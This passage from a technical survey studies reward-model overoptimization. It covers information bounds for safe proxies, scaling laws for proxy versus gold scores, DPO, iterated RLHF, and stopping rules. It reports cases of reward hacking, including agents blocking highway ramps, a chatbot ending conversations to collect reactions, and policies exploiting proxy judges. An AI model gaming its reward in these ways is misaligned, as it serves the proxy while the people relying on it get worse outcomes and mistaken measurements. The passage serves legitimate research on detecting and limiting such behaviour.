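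Testing a proxy on sampled states does not rule out the worst outcome either. Cross and colleagues assume that true value is continuous and lies between 0 and 1 on a bounded space, and they consider a test that limits how often the proxy may differ from true value by more than some tolerance. No matter how strict the test is, some proxy passes it and still has its maximum at the worst possible state, because a narrow enough spike there will almost never show up in the sample. They stress that this shows only that such proxies exist, since their model does not specify how probable they are.

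### Reference values for catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information about preferences a proxy must contain before a highly capable optimizer can safely maximize it. They compare that amount with two reference values.

The contemporary value, V₀, is the highest expected true value of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The primordial value, V̄, is the highest expected true value achievable by choosing a reward function without that information and then maximizing it with full knowledge of the environment. A humanoid robot with an untrained policy would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary reward function might change the world beyond recognition. In March 2026 Marklund and colleagues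 called performance catastrophic if it fell below a safety threshold, V†, between the two values.

They later revised these terms. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, drop the primordial value because it depends on facts about what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, and those facts are not obvious. The new upper reference is the baseline value, the true value that results if nobody deploys the agent. The new lower reference is the orthogonal value, the expected true value of a sequence of states drawn from the simplest distribution that is independent of the designer's preferences. "Simplest" means having the shortest computer program. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

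V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline value, but η is tiny. At η = 1, the agent has undone all of the baseline's benefit over a world unrelated to human preferences. The numerical example is a 48 × 48 grid with one hidden place the designer likes and another the designer dislikes. Past human effort has brought the state near the good place, and continued effort moves it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

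The orthogonal value is usually far above the worst case. In the computer game Minecraft, for example, a very short program can erase a city that players had built by filling the world with random blocks or air, but it would be very unlikely to build the city the designer most detests. This argument is informal and depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the shortest program builds a fine city.

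### How many bits a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues measure how much information a proxy r̂ carries about the true reward r\* by their mutual information, I(r\*; r̂), in bits. A designer who conveys preferences in a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits.

Their toy case has infinitely many outcomes. Each is safe with probability p_safe. Safe outcomes have a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. Independently, each outcome is attainable with probability p_att. The proxy contains no information about which outcomes are attainable, but the optimizer has this information and picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score. The lower bound then follows in four steps.

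1. Sort the outcomes at random into 1/p_att groups, and let one group, also chosen at random, be the attainable one. This gives each outcome the right chance of being attainable.
2. If the proxy contained no information about preferences, the top-scoring outcome in a group would be safe with probability p_safe.
3. To raise that probability to v, the proxy must carry at least d(v, p_safe) bits about the group, where d(v, p) = v · log₂(v/p) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − p)). This is the KL divergence between two biased coins.
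4. The proxy has to work whichever group turns out to be attainable, and the groups are independent, so the requirements add up to at least d(v, p_safe)/p_att bits.

The general theorem has the same form:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p_att) · d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p_att is the highest probability, across outcomes, that an optimizer aiming for a given outcome achieves it, where each outcome's probability is averaged over environments. The term σ̄ is the standard deviation of true reward when the optimizer maximizes the best uninformed reward function, and it allows for negative rewards. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and independent of what the environment makes attainable. Any outcome chosen without knowledge of preferences then has the same expected reward, so the primordial and orthogonal values are equal and the later revision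 does not change the lower reference value in the bound.

If 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants a 90% chance of safety, each group requires 5.5 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the total is 5.5 million bits. A million pairwise choices between randomly selected outcomes supply at most a million bits, which is too few. But 5.5 million bits is less than a megabyte, which is not a prohibitive amount.

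Marklund and colleagues reach much larger totals for a coding agent. They suggest that one outcome, meaning a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and that a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, the bound depends on the information needed to identify any safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to describe a particular one. If half of all outcomes are safe, identifying a safe one takes about one bit, however long its full description is.

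The bound also depends heavily on the independence assumption, under which learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into known cells, with the same reward throughout a cell and independent rewards between cells. The bound keeps its form, but p_att becomes the chance that at least one outcome in a cell is attainable. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If attainability is perfectly correlated within each cell, the bound stays at 5.5 million bits. If instead each cell holds a million outcomes that are attainable independently, a given cell is attainable with probability 0.63, and the bound falls to about 9 bits. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on how preferences generalize and how attainability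 varies among similar outcomes, which the theorems do not determine.

The bound also applies only to a proxy fixed before the agent learns about the environment. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Marklund and colleagues recommend updating the proxy as the agent acts.

### Goldilocks' Law

A proxy with too little information for full optimization can still be useful under a restriction. Marklund and colleagues consider an optimizer that chooses a distribution P over policies to maximize

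λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

P₀ is the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies, and λ, the reciprocal of the penalty weight β used earlier, measures optimization pressure. They prove a theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, that for any information budget above zero, some proxy within the budget and some λ above zero together achieve more than V₀. The theorem assumes finite sets of policies and outcomes, and a positive probability that the best uninformed policies differ in their actual true value.

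In the proof, as λ rises from zero, true value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance, across policies drawn from P₀, between expected proxy reward and expected true reward. Marklund and colleagues use a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent normal noise. The average covariance is then η times the average variance of true value among the base policies, which is positive. A small enough η brings the information about preferences below any budget, but reducing η also makes the initial improvement smaller.

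Unlike the bounds on information, this theorem does not require rewards to be independent across outcomes or cells. It requires only that the noise in the constructed proxy be independent of the true reward. The theorem establishes that true value rises at low pressure, but the fall at high pressure depends on the earlier bounds, which need stronger assumptions. The theorem also shows only that some suitable proxy exists. If a designer's actual proxy is negatively correlated with true value among the base policies, even light optimization lowers true value.

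The theorem also gives no method for finding a good λ, which can depend on very rare behaviour. Suppose half of the base policies lead to a good outcome with a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 1. Nearly all the rest lead to a mediocre outcome with a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 0. A small share lead to a disaster with a true value of 0, which the proxy mistakenly scores as 2. Reweighting the base policies by exp(λ · score), as under the KL penalty earlier, gives the following true values.

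| λ | Disaster share: one in a million | Disaster share: one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 13 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

A λ of 6 is almost ideal if one policy in a million leads to disaster, but it does worse than no optimization if one in a thousand does. As with the earlier glitch, 100 random trials would usually miss the disaster even at the higher rate. At λ = 2 the designer gets most of the available improvement in both cases, but to know that 2 is low enough, the designer needs some estimate of how often the base policy produces outcomes that the proxy badly overrates.

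## How true value changes as optimization increases: the measurements

The theorems so far show that true value can rise and then fall as optimization pressure grows, but not where it peaks for a real reward model. Finding the peak requires measuring true value at many levels of pressure. Human ratings are too expensive for that, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, and recorded how the gold score changed.

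### Two laws for the gold score

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and shift the gold score R so that the base policy averages zero. Gao and colleagues found that

R = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n, and

R = d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. They arrived at both formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fit. The best-of-n formula has since made one successful prediction. They settled on it with data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then held up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small d.

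Setting the derivative of the gold score R to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so R peaks at d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, a − b · log d − b = 0, so R peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where R = b · exp(a/b − 1). When d and R are divided by their values at the peak, the shape of each curve doesn't depend on a or b.

| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
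|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

True value has already made most of its gain at a quarter of the KL divergence where it peaks. At four times the KL divergence of the peak, it has lost all of that gain under best-of-n and over a third of it under reinforcement learning.

Predicting the peak from the early part of a run is harder, because its position is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.2 moves the best-of-n peak from 1.6 nats (n = 12) to 6.25 nats (about n = 1,400), and reducing b from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the reinforcement learning peak from 7 nats to 55.

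As proxies got larger, b fell smoothly enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak gold score from the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same value of a for every proxy size, so a larger proxy helped only by making the peak later and higher. Policy size mattered less, though they tried only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

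The laws describe averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can differ from them. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a remark about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which had the highest gold score, 0.55.

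### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In one experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty's weight. A heavier penalty made training settle at a lower KL divergence. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score, as one would expect from an objective that trades proxy reward against KL, but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

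They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), already limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows the growth of KL divergence from the base policy. They do not know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

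The choice of penalty can matter more in other set-ups. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares a KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy without referring to the base policy. With a well-tuned KL penalty, the divergence rose at first and then grew slowly, and training stayed stable. With the entropy bonus, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL values similar to those that the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached without immediate collapse. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another from the same family.

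### How much gain the preference data can support

The amount of preference data also affects the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences barely better than chance, whatever their size. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, but a single pass over four times as many did substantially better. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

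In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has a true value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible, meaning a candidate answer, with probability p. The designer has M pairwise comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowledge of the true values or the prompt. The base policy chooses among admissible responses without regard to true value, so it averages μ. Any policy that uses the comparisons and stays within K nats of the base policy improves on that average by at most

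σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by K and once by M, and the smaller bound applies.

1. The bound from K uses a general inequality. For any t > 0, the average of t(R − μ) under the optimized policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(t(R − μ)) under the base policy. For normal values that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives σ√(2K).
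2. The bound from M counts responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are admissible. The data contain no information about the rest, so choosing one of the rest gains nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of the best admissible response in the data, and the same exponential method limits that to σ√(2 · log(1 + 2pM)).

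A designer can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses takes about M comparisons and, if the labels are exact, ranks them completely. The policy then draws up to e^K of the admissible ones at random and returns the highest-ranked. This uses at most K nats and gains roughly σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when both quantities in the minimum are large. Since log √M is half of log M, the limit exceeds this gain by a factor of at most about √2. The result also holds for noisy labels if each response is scored by the share of comparisons it wins.

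The useful KL budget therefore grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. With p = 1, 3,000 comparisons support at most log(6,001) = 8.7 nats, and 300,000 comparisons support at most 13.3. This hundredfold increase in data raises the bound on the gain from 4.17σ to 5.16σ, or about 24%. When few responses are relevant to each prompt (p = 0.001), the same increase raises the bound by 81%, though from a much lower starting point.

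The theorem shows that raising the budget above log(1 + 2pM) brings no further benefit, but it doesn't show that doing so causes harm. In the construction that approaches the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's true value given the comparisons, so optimizing it harder makes true value level off but never fall. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured therefore reflect how a trained network scores responses unlike its training data, which this model leaves out.

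Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on sets ranging from 600 comparisons to all 300,000, adding whole prompts at each step. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached under best-of-n, and under the reweighting by exp(score) that a KL penalty implies.

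For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score under best-of-n. A line in √M explained 80.3% and a line in M 57.1%. These results rule out fast growth with data, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, which explained 99.0%. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, and over that range it is nearly a linear function of log M. With the larger proxies and exact labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M). With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

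The experiments also suggest that p = 1 is unrealistic. Best-of-8,192 uses at most 8.0 nats, so at p = 1 the bound from K would be the smaller one once M exceeded about 1,500, and the overall limit would stop rising. But the measured peak kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, so data must have limited the gain to well below the upper bound for p = 1.

### Collecting new preferences between rounds

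A designer can also spread optimization over several rounds, collecting new preferences on the current policy's outputs and training a new proxy each time. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for this. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k),

which exceeds the gain from a single round by b · d · log k. The second round adds 0.69bd, the third 0.41bd and the fourth 0.29bd.

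Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 million and a gold reward model with 7 billion. After the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, each starting from the base policy, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training each proxy on all the preferences collected so far worked best. Using only the newest preferences also prevented the collapse, so the benefit did not come only from more data. Improvements shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

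The tailing-off resembles the log k in the formula, but the resemblance may be accidental. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy and covers only a short distance. In these experiments every round ran at full length, and continuing from the previous policy gave the worst results. Once the policy had overoptimized, later rounds did not repair it, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four.

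### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods train a language model on preferences directly. They start from the earlier formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β, in which π(y) is proportional to π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the proxy reward r gives

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_base(y)) + constant,

so every policy corresponds to a reward function. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy until this implied reward agrees with people's choices between pairs of responses.

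Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants of it at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. For all three methods, the models' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose limit on KL often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning law. *RePO* (2025) reports a good fit for a related method that uses no base policy during training, with d replaced by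 the average gap in implied reward between preferred and rejected responses.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the preference data constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the base policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. Any policy that gives the first two equal probability then minimizes DPO's training loss. This includes a policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but also one with 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, which puts most of its probability on a response that nobody has judged. Unlike the weight on an explicit KL penalty, which it resembles, the parameter β acts only through the responses in the data and does not directly limit the probability of any others.

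The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under one of the variants. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had a weak effect, but in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tests whether a designer can choose a proxy by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, using language models that judge short stories. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes. The proxy judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and either gave a verdict directly or reasoned in writing first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on fixed pairs of human-written stories more often than the direct judges did.

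Reasoning judges usually did worse as a training signal. Policies trained with direct judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, with an average lead of 126 Elo points, or about two wins in three contests. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Accuracy was also a poor predictor of policy quality within one judge's training, where a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well, but these results are a reason not to rely on that finding.

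Restriction clearly reduced true value in this setting. As Raychev and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The recorded KL divergence at those peaks was below 1 nat, so all of these runs were probably still on the rising part of the curve.

The gold judge may itself have been a poor measure of quality by then. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best direct-judge policy began with the same line. When a different language model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the direct-judge version in only 42 of 80 cases.

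### Results with human raters

Gao and colleagues point out that a gold reward model captures the difference between a proxy and its labels, but not the difference between the labels and what people want. A few experiments have measured the curve with human judgments instead. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained summarization policies against one reward model at a range of KL penalties and asked paid labelers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries by the labelers' judgment. With more optimization, the labelers' preference for them fell while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

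They also found that a measure can become less useful without anyone optimizing it. ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the initial models. For summaries from the models trained on human feedback, agreement was about 50%, no better than chance.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), by Dubois, Li and colleagues, reproduces the rise and fall with crowdworkers supplying the training preferences and judging the results. It appeared with PPO, best-of-n and a method that trains on the outputs of best-of-n. It also appeared when 13 simulated annotators, built from language models with different prompts, replaced the crowdworkers and a quarter of the simulated training labels were flipped at random. It disappeared when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the preferences and judged the results, even though that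 prompt agreed with people more often than the noisy simulation did. With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-1,024 scored much higher than PPO, but crowdworkers preferred PPO's answers to those of a reference model 55% of the time and best-of-1,024's answers only 51% of the time.

Dubois and colleagues suspect that disagreement and inconsistency among human annotators weaken the reward model and make overoptimization start sooner. If so, experiments with perfectly consistent gold labels, including Gao and colleagues' main ones, may show true value peaking later than it would with human labels.

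Ratings from ordinary users are cheaper but can hide a decline in quality. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of a chatbot trained partly to attract "Love" reactions, with at least a million prompts for each version. A moderate weight on this signal raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and an aggressive weight raised it by 28%. The aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, but a designer who looked only at the rate of Love reactions would have chosen it.

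### More capable agents and sudden drops

In the language-model experiments, average quality mostly declined gradually. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that true reward can also drop abruptly. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks achieved lower true reward, and for four of those five the drop was sudden.

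In the traffic setting, the controlled cars merged onto the highway with little disturbance when the networks were small. Only above a certain network size did the cars block the ramp, as in the earlier traffic example, and commuting times rose sharply. In the COVID setting, the proxy left out political cost. With larger networks, restrictions began before infections were visible, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restriction low but would have been hard to defend to the public.

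Other increases in capability had similar effects. When cars could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and true reward fell. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, also lowered true reward slightly. In the Atari game, longer training raised true reward at first and then reduced it. Small networks, coarse controls and short training therefore acted as unintended restrictions.

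The type of error mattered too. True reward fell as networks grew for only one of the four proxies that included the right considerations with the wrong weights, but for four of the five that measured something different or covered only part of the system. This agrees with the earlier happiness example, in which a moderately wrong weight reduced true value slightly and an omission reduced it a lot. One proxy, which rewarded the Atari plane for surviving without shooting, was unexpectedly harmless because the agents that survived longer also passed more checkpoints, which earned points in the real game.

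Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have revealed most of the harmful cases, because the two were usually strongly positively correlated across runs of the trained agents. Only the traffic proxy based on average speed was negatively correlated with true reward.

Sudden drops in true value are to be expected when an agent can choose between distinct strategies, because it switches as soon as the new strategy's proxy score exceeds the old one's, even if the two differ greatly in true value. A curve fitted to smaller agents would then not predict the drop. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without the true reward by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tried performed close to chance on at least one task, ranking a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time.

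## Stopping early and planning over shorter horizons

Marklund and colleagues prove that a useful limit on optimization exists for some proxies, but the designer still has to find it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping point that the designer can use without measuring true value during training. The designer has to supply only an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward in the space of possible policies.

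### Policies as points in a polytope

A policy's occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, so it is a point in space. The points for all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward function has one direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

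Karwowski and colleagues measure how much the proxy and true rewards disagree by the angle between their directions. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically, while at 90° moving straight in the proxy's direction leaves true value unchanged.

Steepest ascent on the proxy starts from a policy inside the polytope and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, true value rises at first. When the path hits a face, it turns and follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. This new direction may point away from the true reward, in which case true value falls. The path can turn again at each further face, and the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases, so a fall becomes more likely the longer optimization continues. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow a roughly similar path.

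For a single choice among three actions, the polytope is a triangle. Suppose a help-desk program can give a long answer, give a short answer or refuse, with proxy scores of 5, 4 and 0. The designer does not know whether the long answers are padded or thorough. The true values are 1, 5 and 0 if they are padded, and 5, 3 and 1 if they are thorough. The program starts by choosing each action a third of the time.

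Subtracting the average score of 3 from each proxy score gives the proxy's direction, (2, 1, −3), which has length √14, or about 3.74. Moving in this direction shifts probability from refusals to both kinds of answer until refusals reach zero. After that, only shifting probability from short answers to long ones can raise the proxy.

| Point on the path | Long | Short | Refuse | Proxy score | True value if padded | True value if thorough |
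|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Edge of the triangle | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 4.56 | 2.78 | 4.11 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The angle between proxy and true reward is 60° if long answers are padded and 19° if they are thorough. True value rises throughout in the thorough case, but in the padded case it peaks at the edge and ends below its starting level.

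### The stopping rule

Suppose the path is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. A true reward within θ of the proxy can then lie up to φ + θ away from the direction of movement, and it falls if that total exceeds 90°. This is possible exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. The proxy's gain per unit of distance equals cos φ times the length of the proxy's direction vector, so the designer can check the condition without knowing the true reward. Corollary 1 of the paper gives the rule: stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

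[J_proxy(πᵢ₊₁) − J_proxy(πᵢ)] / ‖μᵢ₊₁ − μᵢ‖ < sin(θ) · ‖M R_proxy‖.

Here μᵢ is the occupancy measure of πᵢ, and θ is the largest angle the designer believes possible. M R_proxy is the proxy reward projected onto the dimensions of the polytope, which is the vector (2, 1, −3) in the example. Geometrically, optimization stops when the path has turned more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so a program that followed it literally would normally stop before its first step.

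In the example, the proxy gains 3.74 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second. With θ = 60° the threshold is 3.24, so the program stops at the edge, which is the best point on the path if long answers are padded. If the designer trusted the proxy to within 10°, the threshold would be 0.65 and the program would not stop, so padded answers would lower true value to 1. With θ = 20° the threshold is 1.28 and the program stops at the edge again. If long answers are thorough, stopping there gives up 0.89 of the 2 points that full optimization would have gained, or 44%.

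Setting θ too high therefore wastes true value, while setting it too low can remove the protection. When the proxy's gain per unit of distance never rises along the path, the stopping point has the highest worst-case true value of any policy on the path. Policies off the path may be better. For example, if long answers are padded, always giving the short one is worth 5, but that policy is not on the path.

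Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective for optimizing over all policies, which rewards movement in the proxy's direction and penalizes movement at right angles to it tan θ times as strongly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has a similar worst-case aim, and trains a classifier to estimate how the policy's occupancy measure differs from a reference policy's. Both methods are closely related to the penalties on occupancy measures in the next section.

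### How much the rule gave up

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small decision problems: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and problems with random transitions. For each problem they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. Exact steepest ascent required too much computation, so they approximated it with two methods that made an initially random policy steadily less random. The experiments produced 30,400 data points.

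True value ended below its peak in 19.3% of cases. It never fell with the stopping rule, but the rule resulted in much less true value than full optimization. The table shows the losses for one of the two methods, and the other method's losses were similar.

| Type of problem | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
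| Grid with rewards at the end | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

The average loss over all the problems is about 26%. In four runs out of five, true value never fell below an earlier peak, so stopping could not have helped. Even in the runs where it did fall, stopping often lost more true value than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those runs, and it implies that stopping breaks even when the fall is about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies. Small falls were much more common than large ones.

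The losses come from guarding against the worst case. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ would fall, even if most of the others would keep rising. In these tests, the rule could use the actual angle between the proxy and the true reward. A real designer would have to estimate an upper limit, and any safety margin would make the rule stop even earlier. The rule therefore suits problems where a fall in true value would be far more harmful than a missed gain. The 19.3% figure is a poor guide to how often that situation arises, because it describes blends of random rewards rather than proxies people designed.

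A designer who can improve the proxy can resume optimizing after stopping. Karwowski and colleagues describe a version in which the stopping rule indicates when to get a better proxy, for example from expert judgments. They prove that if the limit on the angle shrinks to zero over successive proxies, the process ends at the best policy for the true reward. It uses expensive feedback only where the right next step begins to depend on which of the possible rewards is the true one.

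### Planning with a smaller discount factor

Planning over a shorter horizon also limits an optimizer's effort. With a discount factor γ, a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so planning reaches roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. That is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that planning with a smaller γ than the one that defines true value can give a better policy. The error here is in the model of the environment. The planner estimates from limited data how likely each action is to lead to each state, then finds the best policy in the estimated model. Value in that model is the proxy for value in the real environment.

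A smaller γ helps because it gives the planner fewer policies to choose from. At γ = 0, the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state, whatever the transition probabilities are. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. For 10 states and 2 actions, the number grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies (barring ties and a special case in which every state offers the maximum reward). With more options, the planner is more likely to pick a policy that looks good only because the model is wrong.

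Write h for the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) and H for the true horizon. If the data contain n samples of each action in each state and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss compared with the best policy is at most

R_max · (H − h) + 2 · R_max · h² · √( log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n ),

where |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at that γ. The first term covers the rewards that a short horizon ignores, and it shrinks as h grows. The second covers errors in the model, and it grows with h and shrinks with more data. If |Π| is held fixed, the bound is lowest at a horizon proportional to √n, so doubling the horizon takes four times as much data.

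The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose for choosing a horizon. With 10 states, 2 actions, a true γ of 0.99 and 95% confidence, a horizon of 10 steps minimises the bound only when there are about 11,000 samples per state-action pair. Even then, the bound guarantees only that the loss is below 95, and the maximum possible loss is 100.

The effect appeared with far less data in experiments. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size and gave the planner between 5 and 50 recorded trajectories of 10 steps each. As γ increased, the loss fell and then rose. The best γ rose with the amount of data but averaged no more than about 0.65, a horizon of roughly 3 steps, compared with the true horizon of 100. UCT, an algorithm that plans by sampling possible futures from an accurate model, also did best at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased as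 the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Later work supports the link between model accuracy and planning horizon. *POMRL* (2022) reports that better prior knowledge of the environment, like more data, reduces the loss and lengthens the best horizon. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon for each state according to the model's accumulated error nearby, which made learning more efficient. *Certified World Models* (2026) tested planners with two learned models of a simulated two-link arm. Performance peaked at a planning depth of 41 steps with one model and 78 with the other, and planning 164 or more steps ahead never succeeded. The best depth for each model was about half the number of steps over which its predictions stayed within a set error, so a designer could estimate a reasonable depth without trying many.

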